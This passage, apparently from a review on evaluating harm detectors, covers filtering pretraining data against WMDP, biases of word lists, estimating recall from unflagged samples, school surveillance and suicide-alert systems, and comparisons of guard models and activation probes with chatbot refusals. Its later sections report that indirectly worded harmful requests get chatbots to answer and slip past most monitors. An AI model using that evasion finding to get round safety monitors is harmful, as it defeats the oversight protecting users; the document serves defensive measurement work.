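Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole training corpus, so the team filtered with the small trained model, either alone or combined with one of two other detectors. They then trained new models from scratch on the filtered data, keeping the number of training examples the same with and without filtering.

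With Claude 3.5 Sonnet added as a second step, the filter did slightly worse than no filter, as the resulting models scored slightly higher on WMDP than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, or that written instructions convey the meaning of "harmful" less well than labelled examples do. The experiment doesn't show how Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have done as the only filter. But both detectors had scored at least 0.94 on the synthetic test, so their failure together is a reason to distrust that test as well as the combined filter.

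Adding the name list, so that a document was removed if either detector flagged it, gave no consistent improvement. Chen and colleagues think the trained model may already have caught much of the harmful text containing the listed names, in which case the list would have caught little more.

The experiment may also have been too insensitive to detect a small benefit. The filter they finally chose, the trained model alone, lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. They call this a 33% reduction because guessing already gives 25%:

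reduction = (33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%.

If the 0.4 is a standard error, the true reduction could be from about 22% to 44%. A name list that made the filter 10% more effective would lower accuracy by only another 0.3 points.

The same calculation for O'Brien and colleagues' list-only filter gives a reduction of 46%, from 52.8% to 39.9% on the full biology exam. That doesn't show that a word list is better than a trained classifier, because the studies covered different subjects and used different models and data. Chen and colleagues also reported a setting that caused no significant loss on any of their tests of harmless abilities. They never filtered with the name list alone, so we don't know whether it would have worked as well as the biology list.

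### Overlap between the detectors and the exam

O'Brien and colleagues used the WMDP papers at almost every stage. The papers supplied the terms on the list, many of the classifier's training examples, the held-out documents for testing both, and the abstracts included in the prompt for some questions. WMDP's creators had also used papers from the collection to write the exam.

The filter could have failed to lower scores, because the list's builders didn't use the exam questions and the models still learned from hundreds of millions of other documents. But a list made from these papers is bound to contain much of the exam's vocabulary. If people on a forum described a dangerous technique in everyday language, and none of the papers mentioned it, the list would miss their posts and the model could learn the technique, but WMDP-Bio would have no question about it. The exam is therefore least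 likely to reveal the misses that matter most for a word list.

Building the list from half of the papers and testing the model on questions from the other half would reduce the overlap. O'Brien and colleagues couldn't do this because Li and colleagues haven't disclosed which question came from which paper. An exam written by people who had never seen the collection would be better still.

*SHRED* (2026) checks whether the correct answers to WMDP questions share words with the papers. In 92.9% of WMDP-Bio questions and 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, the correct answer contains at least one word of seven or more characters that also appears in the papers. Many of these matches are coincidences, and *SHRED* concludes that a substantial fraction of WMDP questions depend on knowledge from outside the papers.

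If that is true of the biology part, O'Brien and colleagues' result is more impressive, because their list would have removed knowledge that its source papers didn't contain. However, almost any long biological word will appear in more than 20,000 papers, so this kind of matching can't settle the question. Splitting the exam questions by whether they contain a term from the list would be more informative. If accuracy fell just as much on the questions without one, the overlap in vocabulary would be much less of a concern. O'Brien and colleagues could check this with the models they have already trained.

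In Chen and colleagues' study, the overlap is instead between the synthetic test and the final evaluation. They created the harmful test documents from WMDP questions and later used WMDP questions to test the filtered models, though they don't describe using WMDP to build their detectors. They also used MMLU science questions both for the harmless documents and to check that the filtered models still knew ordinary science. This overlap should have made the synthetic test unusually good at predicting the final result, but the test failed to predict it for the combined filter. A test built from unrelated material might well do worse.

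WMDP is also an imperfect measure of dangerous knowledge. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that human raters judged 20 of a sample of 128 WMDP cybersecurity questions to test nothing dangerous. One asks which command changes a file's permissions. A filter that removed such basic computing knowledge would lower the model's accuracy on these questions and so appear more effective.

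### What the lists removed by mistake

To get training examples for their classifier, O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B label about 75,000 web documents that their keyword list had flagged. It labelled 8,538 as containing the knowledge they wanted to remove and 66,327 as harmless. These labels give a rough estimate of 11% for the list's precision on web pages, far below the 44% in their mixed test set, even though they had told the model to count borderline documents as dangerous.

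At that precision, removing everything the list flagged meant discarding about 35 million web documents, about 30 million of them harmless. The true number of harmless documents could be quite different, because the labels come from a language model and the researchers may still have been adjusting the list when they collected the labels.

The classifier didn't catch all of these mistakes. The list and classifier together removed, for example, a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, a news story about oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering from the final phase. They also removed ordinary medical research, such as a review of whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease.

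Little of this showed up in the general tests. In a summary of the work, O'Brien and colleagues say the results led them to think that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. That may be true for tests like MMLU, but a model could lose much of what it knew about hepatitis without getting worse at predicting the last word of a story. The researchers also left virology out of their test of harmless biology because it overlaps so much with WMDP-Bio, so they can't show that the list separates dangerous virology from the kind a doctor needs.

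*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes the trade-off between missing dangerous text and discarding useful text as inevitable, but filters can make it less severe. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, and their models lost less knowledge of biology for the same loss of medical knowledge. They used trained classifiers, but developers could also use a word list to cut only the sentences around a match.

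The obscenity list used to filter C4 shows another drawback of removing whole documents. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, the list reduced C4 from 395 million documents to 365 million. The removed documents were about 8% of the total but contained 21% of the text. On average, they were more than three times as long as the documents that stayed, presumably because a longer text has more chances to contain a listed word. The list also disproportionately removed documents in African American English and documents about LGBTQ+ identities.

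*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) compared the same list with other filters on recent web pages. The researchers took five samples of about 103,000 documents each, found mentions of people listed in the public database Wikidata, and counted how many each filter would remove. They grouped the people by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial", a category that also includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the percentage of mentions removed.

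| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Short version of Hatebase | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| FastText classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check, a trained classifier | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |

C4's word list removed mentions of Western women almost twice as often as mentions of Western men. Two of the three trained classifiers removed far fewer mentions overall but had a larger imbalance. One of them, profanity-check, removed mentions of Western women about four times as often as mentions of Western men.

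These percentages come from removing single sentences. C4's builders removed whole documents, which would probably have cost every group more mentions.

Some of the most common matches look like mistakes. The top matches for C4's list include "dick", and some of these are probably men called Dick, because every sentence in Stranisci and Hardmeier's test names a person. Stranisci and Hardmeier interpret the list's top matches as evidence of a focus on pornography, and *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), another audit that includes the list, describes it as sexual vocabulary. The short version of Hatebase, which Davidson and colleagues had published as a more precise alternative to the full list, has "married to" among its top five matches, so it would flag any sentence about whom someone is married to.

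Other removals were probably what the lists' users wanted. Among Western women, pornographic actors lost the most mentions, and Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such text isn't necessarily bad. Since nobody labelled the removed sentences as harmful or harmless, we can't tell from their figures how much of the imbalance comes from mistakes. Someone could find out by reading a few hundred removed sentences per group.

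## What records of live use can and cannot show

Organisations that run a harm detector on live messages usually have staff review each alert and decide whether the message was harmful. After a few months, the organisation knows the detector's precision in the target setting, how much work the alerts create, and what happened to the people who triggered them.

Staff rarely read the messages that a detector did not flag, so records of live use contain almost nothing about recall. If a detector flags 10,000 messages and 4,000 of them turn out to be harmful, the records don't show whether it missed a few hundred other harmful messages or tens of thousands.

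### Keyword searches in a lawsuit

The classic measurement of this blind spot comes from a lawsuit. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested STAIRS, an IBM program that searched documents for words and combinations of words. A company had loaded almost 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, into it for its defense. *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) reports that the suit was for $237 million and concerned the construction of San Francisco's BART rail system.

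Two of the company's lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned them into keyword searches. The lawyers read the results and could ask for as many new searches as they liked. They had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents, and a search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had reached that level.

Precision was easy to measure and averaged 79%. To measure recall, Blair and Maron had to find relevant documents that the searches had missed. Less than 2% of the collection was relevant to most requests, so a random sample of the whole collection would have had to be very large. Instead, they sampled from groups of documents that seemed likely to contain missed ones.

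Blair later explained how they formed these groups. For a search requiring the words "train", "door" and "fault", one group would contain documents with "train" and "door" but not "fault", another those with "door" alone, and so on for six groups in all. Blair and Maron drew random samples from the groups and sent them to the lawyer who had made the request, without revealing that the searches had missed these documents. They also sent the lawyers some documents more than once, and the lawyers' judgements were almost perfectly consistent.

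Average recall over 40 requests was 20%, ranging from 3% to 79%. (Blair and Maron used the other 11 requests to check their methods.) The 20% is a maximum, because the parts of the collection they didn't sample may have contained more relevant documents.

The searches failed mostly because people described the same thing in different words. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, so the paralegals searched for "accident" along with some names. But the people involved, who were perhaps to blame, tended to write about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". For another request, the paralegals used three key terms, and Blair and Maron found 26 more that retrieved relevant documents. Misspellings such as "guage" hid other relevant documents.

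The lawyers could not have noticed any of this, because they saw only the documents that the searches found. About four in five of those were useful. Blair and Maron suspected that the lawyers were confusing precision with recall. Precision was higher, at 85%, for the requests where the first results satisfied the lawyers, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

IBM said its own studies had found recall of 80% to 90%. Salton (1986), a leading researcher on text retrieval, objected instead that the STAIRS result was typical of existing systems and even rather good, in a passage that Blair quotes. His objection defends STAIRS against its rivals, but it doesn't dispute the measurement, and it makes the outlook for keyword searching in general worse.

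The 20% recall figure doesn't apply to blocklists. A single common word could retrieve over 10,000 documents from STAIRS, so the paralegals often required a document to contain four or five terms, and each added term excluded some relevant documents. A blocklist flags any message that contains a listed word, so it will usually have higher recall and lower precision. The lawyers' misjudgement applies more widely. They knew the case well and read everything the searches found, yet overestimated recall by a factor of nearly four.

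### Estimating recall from unflagged messages

A moderator can estimate recall by having people read a random sample of the unflagged messages. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, gives the calculation, which for a fully reviewed set of flags comes down to

estimated misses = unflagged messages × share of the sample that is harmful

estimated recall = harmful messages flagged / (harmful messages flagged + estimated misses).

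Suppose the detector that flagged 10,000 messages had scanned 1,000,000, leaving 990,000 unflagged. Reviewers read a random sample of 2,000 unflagged messages and find 6 harmful ones, or 0.3%. At that rate, the detector missed about 2,970 harmful messages. It caught 4,000, so its recall is 4,000 / 6,970, or about 57%. Because this estimate rests on only six harmful messages, the true recall could be anywhere from roughly 38% to 79%. The table shows how the range depends on the number of messages read.

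| Unflagged messages read | Harmful ones found | Estimated recall | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 385 | 1 | 61% | 22% to 98% |
| 2,000 | 6 | 57% | 38% to 79% |
| 30,000 | 90 | 57% | 52% to 63% |

At ten seconds per message, reading the messages in the last row would take about 83 hours, which is a lot for a volunteer moderator but not for a large platform.

Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, complain that vendors who sell document searches to lawyers often misuse the smaller sample sizes. A random sample of 385 documents gives a margin of error of at most five percentage points, and one of 2,400 gives about two, so vendors imply that they have measured recall that accurately. But the margin applies to the share of sampled documents that are relevant. When that share is 0.3%, an error of a few tenths of a point is enough to change the recall estimate completely.

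The estimate is most misleading when none of the 2,000 sampled messages is harmful. The formula then gives a recall of 100%, but the detector could still have missed up to about 1,480 harmful messages among the 990,000. The sample shows only that recall is above about 73% (with 95% confidence).

Webber gives the example of a search that retrieved 25% of the relevant documents, leaving a set in which 3% of documents were relevant. If reviewers read a sample of 100 documents from that set, about one sample in 20 will contain nothing relevant, which makes the estimated recall 100%. The average estimate is 31%, above the true 25%. Webber points out that this upward bias gives people who evaluate their own searches a perverse incentive to read fewer documents.

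Reviewers can estimate recall more precisely with the same effort by reading more of the messages that are likely to be harmful, as Blair and Maron did. Suppose a guard model picks out 20,000 of the 990,000 unflagged messages as suspicious. Reviewers read 1,000 of those and find 120 harmful ones, then read 1,000 of the other 970,000 and find none. This puts recall between about 41% and 67%, a clearly narrower range than 38% to 79%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 970,000 messages the guard model didn't pick out. If reviewers skipped those, they would get a much narrower range, but for the maximum possible recall rather than the actual recall.

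Reviewers shouldn't know which messages the detector flagged. Grossman and Cormack compare reviewers who have this information to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people who knew the answer. Mixing flagged and unflagged messages before review removes the most obvious cue.

Testing the detector on messages with known labels, as in the AutoMod audit, avoids the search for rare misses but doesn't measure recall on what users write.

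### School monitoring software

Thousands of American school districts use software that scans what students write on school accounts and alerts officials to signs of violence or self-harm. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, reports on alerts obtained from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, through a public records request. The district's software, Gaggle, flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 from homework.

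New West Record's *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance* describes Gaggle as using machine-learning algorithms to look for possible signs of bullying, self-harm or suicide, so it is not purely rule-based. Some of its mistakes still look like those of a keyword list. One Lawrence student said Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because the essay contained the words "mental health".

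The precision of a little over one third measures the whole service, not just the software. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Gaggle says trained staff check flagged material for false positives before reporting it to a school, though a lawsuit by Lawrence students alleges that the company outsources this work. If reviewers had already removed obvious false positives, the software's own precision was lower.

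The staff check can also lower recall, because a reviewer may dismiss a real warning. Grossman and Cormack give the example of three successive steps that catch 70%, 80% and 75% of the relevant items they receive, so that together they catch only 42%.

Lawrence officials say that Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. They may well be right, and that would be a serious argument for keeping the software even with two false alarms for every useful alert. But the district's counts don't show how many threats Gaggle missed, or how many of the threats it detected would have been reported anyway by a teacher or friend. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, says that companies usually hide data on how accurate their alerts are, and cites an Associated Press report that no independent research has confirmed that the products work.

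Some false alarms had consequences for students. Lawrence officials called students from a photography class to the principal's office because Gaggle had wrongly flagged their photos as nudity. The system had already deleted the photos from their school accounts, so the students could prove the mistake only if they had their own copies.

In Polk County, Florida, a district with over 100,000 students, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in four years. These led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts, under a state law that lets authorities order a mental health evaluation. The hospitalisations don't confirm that the alerts were right, because the alerts helped to cause them and they are therefore not independent evidence.

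An arrest in Tennessee shows the same problem with reference labels. Friends of a 13-year-old girl had teased her by calling her Mexican, and she replied in a school chat with a joke about killing "all the Mexico's" on Thursday. Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. Her mother says officers strip-searched the girl and she spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the message as a teachable moment.

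A school that counts police action as confirmation would record this alert as a success, but if the test is whether the girl intended to hurt anyone, the alert was probably a false alarm. A published precision figure for school monitoring therefore means little without the rule officials used to decide which alerts were correct.

### Keyword detection of suicidal thoughts

HealthySMS is a purely rule-based system that a clinic in San Francisco tried with 17 teenagers in group therapy for depression. It texted them every day to ask about their mood, and alerted their care providers if a reply contained a listed word or phrase, such as "die", "kill" or "cut". Haack, Armstrong and colleagues (2024), in *HealthySMS Text Messaging System Adjunct to Adolescent Group Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, report that it flagged 76 of 1,002 messages. The research team reviewed the flagged messages and found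 that only 2 expressed a real risk, so precision was under 3%.

This may be acceptable in a small clinic. The alerts went to providers who already knew the teenagers and were trained to respond, so a false alarm mainly took up some of the provider's time. At the same rate, a service with a million messages would have to handle about 76,000 alerts. A clinician could read all 926 unflagged messages in a day and measure recall directly, but the result would still be very uncertain because the whole collection contains only a few risky messages.

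*Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Cerebral, an online mental health provider, that used a list of 275 words and phrases to select patient messages for a trained statistical model to score. In October 2022, patients sent 102,471 messages, and the list selected 9,795 of them. About 6% of the selected messages were real crises. After the model removed most of the others, precision was 66%.

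Crisis specialists read every alert before anyone contacted the patient, and their verdicts served as the reference labels. A wrong flag therefore took up some of a specialist's time but had no direct effect on the patient. Specialists typically saw a crisis message about ten minutes after the patient sent it. Before the system, response times averaged over nine hours. Live records are good evidence for an improvement like this because it depends only on the messages the system caught.

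The recall figures are harder to trust. Swaminathan and colleagues put the list's recall at 99.3%, with four missed crises. They counted a miss only if other staff noticed the message and passed it to the crisis team, and they presumed all other unflagged messages were harmless. Staff reviewed the unflagged messages, and company policy required them to pass on every crisis, so this was a real second check. But if a patient described a crisis too indirectly for either the list or the staff to catch it, the message counted as harmless.

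The paper also gives two counts of the crises without a listed phrase, four in the text and 28 in a table of message characteristics. The higher count would put the list's recall at about 95%. A blind sample would be a useful check on both counts, but it would have to be large. If reviewers read 2,000 of the 92,676 messages that the list had not selected and found no crisis, they would have shown only that its recall was above about 80%. An earlier test by the same team couldn't measure recall because the team had excluded every message without a listed phrase.

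Text written by clinicians is easier to search by keyword than text written by patients. *Incidence of suicidality in people with depression over a 10-year period*, a study of records from a large UK mental health service, used a rule-based search for words beginning with "suicid" and "ideat", with further rules about the surrounding text. Clinicians learn to write "suicidal ideation", so two word stems may cover most of what they record. Patients are much more likely than clinicians to write phrases like "tired of being alive", which Cerebral's list missed. The consequences of a wrong match also differ, since in a research study it only puts a patient in the wrong group for the analysis.

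Even a careful review of medical records may measure only a detector's precision. In *Improving ascertainment of suicidal ideation and suicide attempt with natural language processing*, reviewers checked the 200 patients whom a language-processing system had ranked highest for suicidal thoughts and found that the system was right about 98.5% of them. That figure does not cover patients ranked lower, where false positives and missed cases are both likely to be.

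Live records sometimes don't even show a detector's precision. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, report on Sona, their company's mental health chatbot, which uses a large language model instead of rules to look for suicidal thoughts in conversations. All users answered a questionnaire that asked about such thoughts. In the second phase of the study, the two methods together flagged 172 of 650 people over 30 days. Clinicians phoned or texted them to assess the risk but reached only 73, so they couldn't establish whether the alerts for the other 99 were right.

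The questionnaire gives the company a way to look for cases the chat monitor missed. If someone reports suicidal thoughts on the questionnaire and the monitor raises no alert, a clinician can read that person's conversations to see whether there was anything to detect. This doesn't require reading thousands of harmless conversations, but it can't identify people who don't disclose suicidal thoughts in either the questionnaire or the chat.

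### Changing vocabulary

A recall figure also goes out of date because people find new words for the same things, a problem called drift. Cerebral's team kept adding phrases to its list as they found new wording while labelling messages. In the STAIRS documents, a system that the lawyers knew as "trap correction" was also called the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" and, in documents about tests in another city, the "air truck". Blair and Maron spent over 40 hours tracing these names and stopped only because they ran out of time.

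Words on the list can also acquire harmless meanings. When teenagers write "I'm dead" to mean that something is funny, a list that includes "dead" will raise more false alarms. Staff will notice this quickly, since they have to read the alerts. New harmful wording is harder to notice because it produces no alerts. The invented figures below are for a detector that scans a million messages each year.

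| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Messages flagged | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful messages flagged | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Harmful messages missed | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Precision | 40% | 40% |
| Recall | 80% | 50% |

The operator's records contain only the first two rows and the precision, which are the same in both years. The second year has more harmful text, and more of it uses words that aren't on the list. If the amount of harmful text had stayed the same, the detector would have flagged fewer harmful messages, and the operator might have concluded that the platform was becoming safer.

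Repeating the sample of unflagged messages every year would help, but a small sample will detect only large changes. In this example, 2,000 unflagged messages would contain about two harmful ones in the first year and eight in the second. Even if the true rate had not changed, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in nine. User reports also help, because a few reported messages with the same unfamiliar phrase are enough to justify adding it to the list.

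Changes to the software have the same effect on old results. After the mistake with the photography class, Lawrence officials adjusted Gaggle's settings to reduce false alerts. A drop in false alerts would look like an improvement in the district's records even if the new settings also suppressed real warnings. The district could check by running the old alerts through the new settings and reading the ones that disappear. Officials have already judged all of the alerts once, and there are only about 1,200, so this would take a few hours.

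## Comparing a detector with the safeguard it would replace

Most of the tests described so far measure one detector at a time. An organisation that already has a safeguard needs to know what would change if it switched, and it can't learn that from the new detector's score alone.

Suppose the organisation runs its existing safeguard and a new detector on the same 1,000 harmful requests.

| | Detector stops | Detector misses | Total |
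|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard stops | 680 | 220 | 900 |
| Safeguard misses | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Using the detector alongside the safeguard stops 920 requests, 20 more than the safeguard stops alone. Replacing the safeguard with the detector stops those 20 but misses 220 that the safeguard stopped.

The totals of 900 and 700 are not enough to calculate the marginal catch. With those totals, the detector and the safeguard could share anywhere from 600 to 700 catches, so the marginal catch could be anywhere from 0 to 100. If their errors were independent, the detector would catch 70% of the 100 requests that the safeguard missed, or about 70. It catches only 20 because many of the requests that the safeguard misses are also hard for the detector to catch.

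### Matching false-alarm rates

Any detector can catch more harm by flagging more of everything, so a fair comparison also needs equal false-alarm rates. Most guard models produce a score, and evaluators can move the cut-off until the two detectors wrongly flag the same share of harmless requests. A word list usually gives only a yes or a no. In that case, evaluators can measure the list's false-alarm rate and set the guard model's cut-off to match it. (If one detector catches more harm and also raises fewer false alarms, no adjustment is necessary.)

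The same reasoning applies to adding a detector, because it adds false alarms too. Suppose the detector in the example also flags 1% of the harmless requests that the safeguard lets through. The organisation could instead adjust the safeguard's cut-off until it wrongly flags another 1% of those requests. If that would stop 30 more harmful requests, it would be better than adding the detector, which stops 20 more for the same number of false alarms.

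### How much worse is acceptable

An organisation may accept a slightly weaker safeguard if it is much cheaper or easier to audit. A non-inferiority test is designed for this situation. The organisation decides before the test how much recall it is willing to lose, and accepts the replacement only if the largest plausible loss is smaller than this margin. If it chose the margin after seeing the results, it could always pick one wide enough for the replacement to pass.

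When both safeguards run on the same requests, the loss and its standard error depend only on the requests where they differ:

loss = (old only − new only) / n

standard error = √(old only + new only − (old only − new only)² / n) / n

Here "old only" is the number of requests that only the old safeguard stops, "new only" is the number that only the new one stops, and n is the number of harmful requests tested. The table shows three invented tests of the same replacement.

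| Harmful requests tested | Old only | New only | Loss in recall | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9 | 8 | 0.5 points | −3.5 to 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 40 | 0.5 points | −1.3 to 2.3 |
| 2,000 | 90 | 80 | 0.5 points | −0.8 to 1.8 |

With a margin of two points, the replacement passes only in the largest test. An ordinary significance test would show no significant difference in any of the three. That doesn't mean the two safeguards are equally good, though people often read it that way. Smaller tests are more likely to show no significant difference, so someone who wanted to push a replacement through could test it on very few requests.

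A margin on the average also isn't enough by itself. Two percentage points of 2,000 requests is 40 requests, and all 40 could be of the most dangerous kind. An organisation can set a separate, stricter margin for those requests, but the test will then need to include enough of them.

### Monitors compared with the chatbot's own refusals

Most chatbots are already trained to refuse harmful requests. A separate monitor that screens requests adds protection only when it catches a harmful request the chatbot would have answered. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measures how often that happens.

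Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and had a language model write three versions of each that ask for the same thing but state the aim indirectly, directly or bluntly. Karne sent every version to Google's Gemma 4 31B eight times and counted it as answered if Gemma complied at least once. Gemma answered 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

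Four of the seven monitors are guard models that read the text. The other three read the chatbot's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a request. Two are probes, small classifiers trained on activations, and the third, Latent Guard, compares a request's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless requests. Karne set every monitor's cut-off so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts.

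| Monitor | Recall, all blunt versions | Recall, indirect versions the chatbot refused | Recall, indirect versions it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 99% | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 94% | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 99% | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 87% | 66% | 24% |

Gpt-oss-safeguard caught far more of the requests that the chatbot answered than Llama Guard 3 did, but someone who tested only the blunt versions would choose Llama Guard 3, because its recall on them is 94% compared with 76%. The chatbot refused all but 12 of the blunt requests by itself, and of those 12, Llama Guard 3 caught six and gpt-oss-safeguard five. Of the 340 indirect requests that the chatbot answered, gpt-oss-safeguard caught about 187 and Llama Guard 3 about 14.

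Adding a second monitor helped very little. Karne looked at the 344 requests that the chatbot refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. The best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, let 153 of them through. The best pair let 108 through but raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.8%. When Karne allowed gpt-oss-safeguard alone the same 1.8% rate, it let 116 through, so the second monitor accounted for only 8 of the 45 additional requests caught.

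When each pair of monitors was limited to an overall false-alarm rate of 1%, no pair beat gpt-oss-safeguard alone by flagging every request that either monitor flagged. Averaging the two monitors' scores beat it for one of the 21 pairs. In 15 of the pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

Karne argues that the chatbot and the monitors share a weakness, because both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. An experiment on Qwen3Guard supports this. Karne computed the average difference between the guard's activations on blunt and indirect versions of requests, then added that difference while the guard processed the indirect requests that the chatbot had answered. The share flagged rose from 26% to 100%, although the text was unchanged. Adding a difference computed from harmless requests raised the share to 96%, and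 a random change of the same size had no effect. This is strong evidence that bluntness by itself affects Qwen3Guard, but Karne ran the experiment on only that guard.

Karne had two language models grade the chatbot's answers against the original request, and for 297 of the 344 requests, both rated at least one answer harmful. This mostly answers the objection that an indirect request is simply a milder one, which a monitor is right to let through. It's less clear how much the problem matters in live use, because these 344 requests are by definition the ones where wording changes the chatbot's behaviour. The chatbot answered only 60 of the 647 requests in the benchmarks' original wording.

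Karne tested no rule-based detector. A word list probably has the same weakness, since a request that states its aim bluntly is more likely to contain a word that names the harm. We don't know how large the gap would be, but it would be easy to measure because Karne has released the requests, the monitors' scores, and labels for which versions the chatbot answered. Anyone with a word list could count how many of the 340 answered requests contain a listed word, measure the list's false-alarm rate on the same harmless prompts, and compare the count with a guard model's at that false-alarm rate.

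The comparison should also include a better version of the existing safeguard. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests at all three levels of bluntness. Its recall on unseen, answered indirect requests rose from 24% to 89%, with the cut-off again set at 1% false alarms. But it also wrongly flagged 9.4% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 0.4%. An organisation with a weak guard model might gain more from retraining it than from adding a word list.

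### Refusal treated as a detector

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, treated each model's refusals as a detector and compared monitors with it. A refusal has no cut-off to adjust, so they set each monitor's cut-off to flag exactly as many harmless prompts as the model had refused, typically about 4.5%.

They tested 15 openly available models on 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts. Most of the prompts were existing ones, rewritten so that their wording pointed to the wrong answer. These are the median results.

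| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Latent Guard, reading activations at the end of the request | 23% |
| Classifier based on single words and word pairs | 24% |
| Linear probe, reading activations at the end of the request | 31% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, reading activations just before the reply | 44% |

The apparent success of activation monitors in the last row may partly reflect the model's decision to refuse, which also shows up in the activations just before the reply. To separate the effect of the prompt from that of the decision, Mishra and colleagues used prompts that one model refused and another answered. A monitor that responds only to the prompt should give the same result on both models, whereas one that responds to the decision should match what its own model does. The late version of Latent Guard tended to match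 its own model's decision.

This held across all 38 monitors they built from activations. Monitors with a strong connection to their own model's decision beat its refusals by four to ten points, compared with at most three for those with little connection. The better monitors were therefore mostly detecting the refusal early, and a monitor that does only that can't catch a request the model is entirely willing to answer. The result doesn't extend to separately trained detectors. Llama Guard 3 did better than the refusals, and a commercial classifier did better still.

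Mishra and colleagues divide the effect of a replacement into the same two parts as the example with 1,000 requests:

change in recall = share the safeguard misses × detector's recall on those − share the safeguard catches × detector's miss rate on those.

In that example, this is 0.10 × 20% − 0.90 × 24.4%, or a loss of 20 points. The late version of Latent Guard caught 18% of the harmful prompts that the model answered and missed 6% of those it refused, which gives 0.68 × 18% − 0.32 × 6%, or a gain of about 10 points. (These are medians, which don't combine exactly. The median gain across the 15 models was 7.4 points.)

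Most of that gain may not be real, because the researchers identified refusals by phrase matching, which understated the existing safeguard and overstated what the monitor added. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts, none containing a refusal phrase, only 13 gave harmful help. Many of the rest were refusals worded differently or harmless partial answers. If the same share held for the answered prompts that the monitor flagged, its marginal catch would fall from 12 points to about one. The true figure could be higher, since the researchers also read the openings of 12 replies to flagged prompts, and three or four complied outright.

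The choice of harmless prompts also affects the comparison. When Mishra and colleagues matched false-alarm rates only on harmless prompts containing alarming words, a linear probe beat the models' refusals by 47 points. But at that cut-off, the probe wrongly flagged 59% of another group of harmless prompts, while the models had refused about 4% of them. A word list would be especially sensitive to which harmless prompts are used.

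The word-based classifier is the closest of the study's detectors to a rule-based one. It learned from 4,000 examples how much weight to give each word and pair of words. On new prompts from the same sources as its training examples, it scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one at least 96% of the time, but this fell to 75% on the rewritten prompts. A handwritten list would probably do no better because it can't weigh one word against another, although an expert may know dangerous terms that the examples lack. The rewritten prompts are meant to mislead detectors that rely on wording, so the 24% is a stress-test result, not an estimate for ordinary traffic.

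### One filter in front of five chatbots

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests four filters on 1,100 harmful medical queries written for the study and 1,000 harmless questions from a medical exam.

| Filter | Harmful queries blocked | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 98.6% | 7.4% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 98.5% | 5.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 3.8% |
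| OpenAI's moderation service | 46.0% | 0.2% |

The gap between 98% and 46% exaggerates the difference in quality, because the false-alarm rates are very different. At a stricter cut-off, the guard models would presumably also block fewer harmful queries. Some of the figures are also uncertain, because Li and colleagues count 1,044 blocked queries for ShieldGemma, which is 94.9% rather than 98.5%, and elsewhere put its false-alarm rate at 1.3%.

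Their results for complete systems are more useful. They placed each filter in front of several chatbots and measured how many of the 1,100 queries still got an unsafe reply. The table compares these results with what OpenAI's service would have achieved if its errors had been independent of the chatbot's. It would then have removed 46% of each chatbot's unsafe replies.

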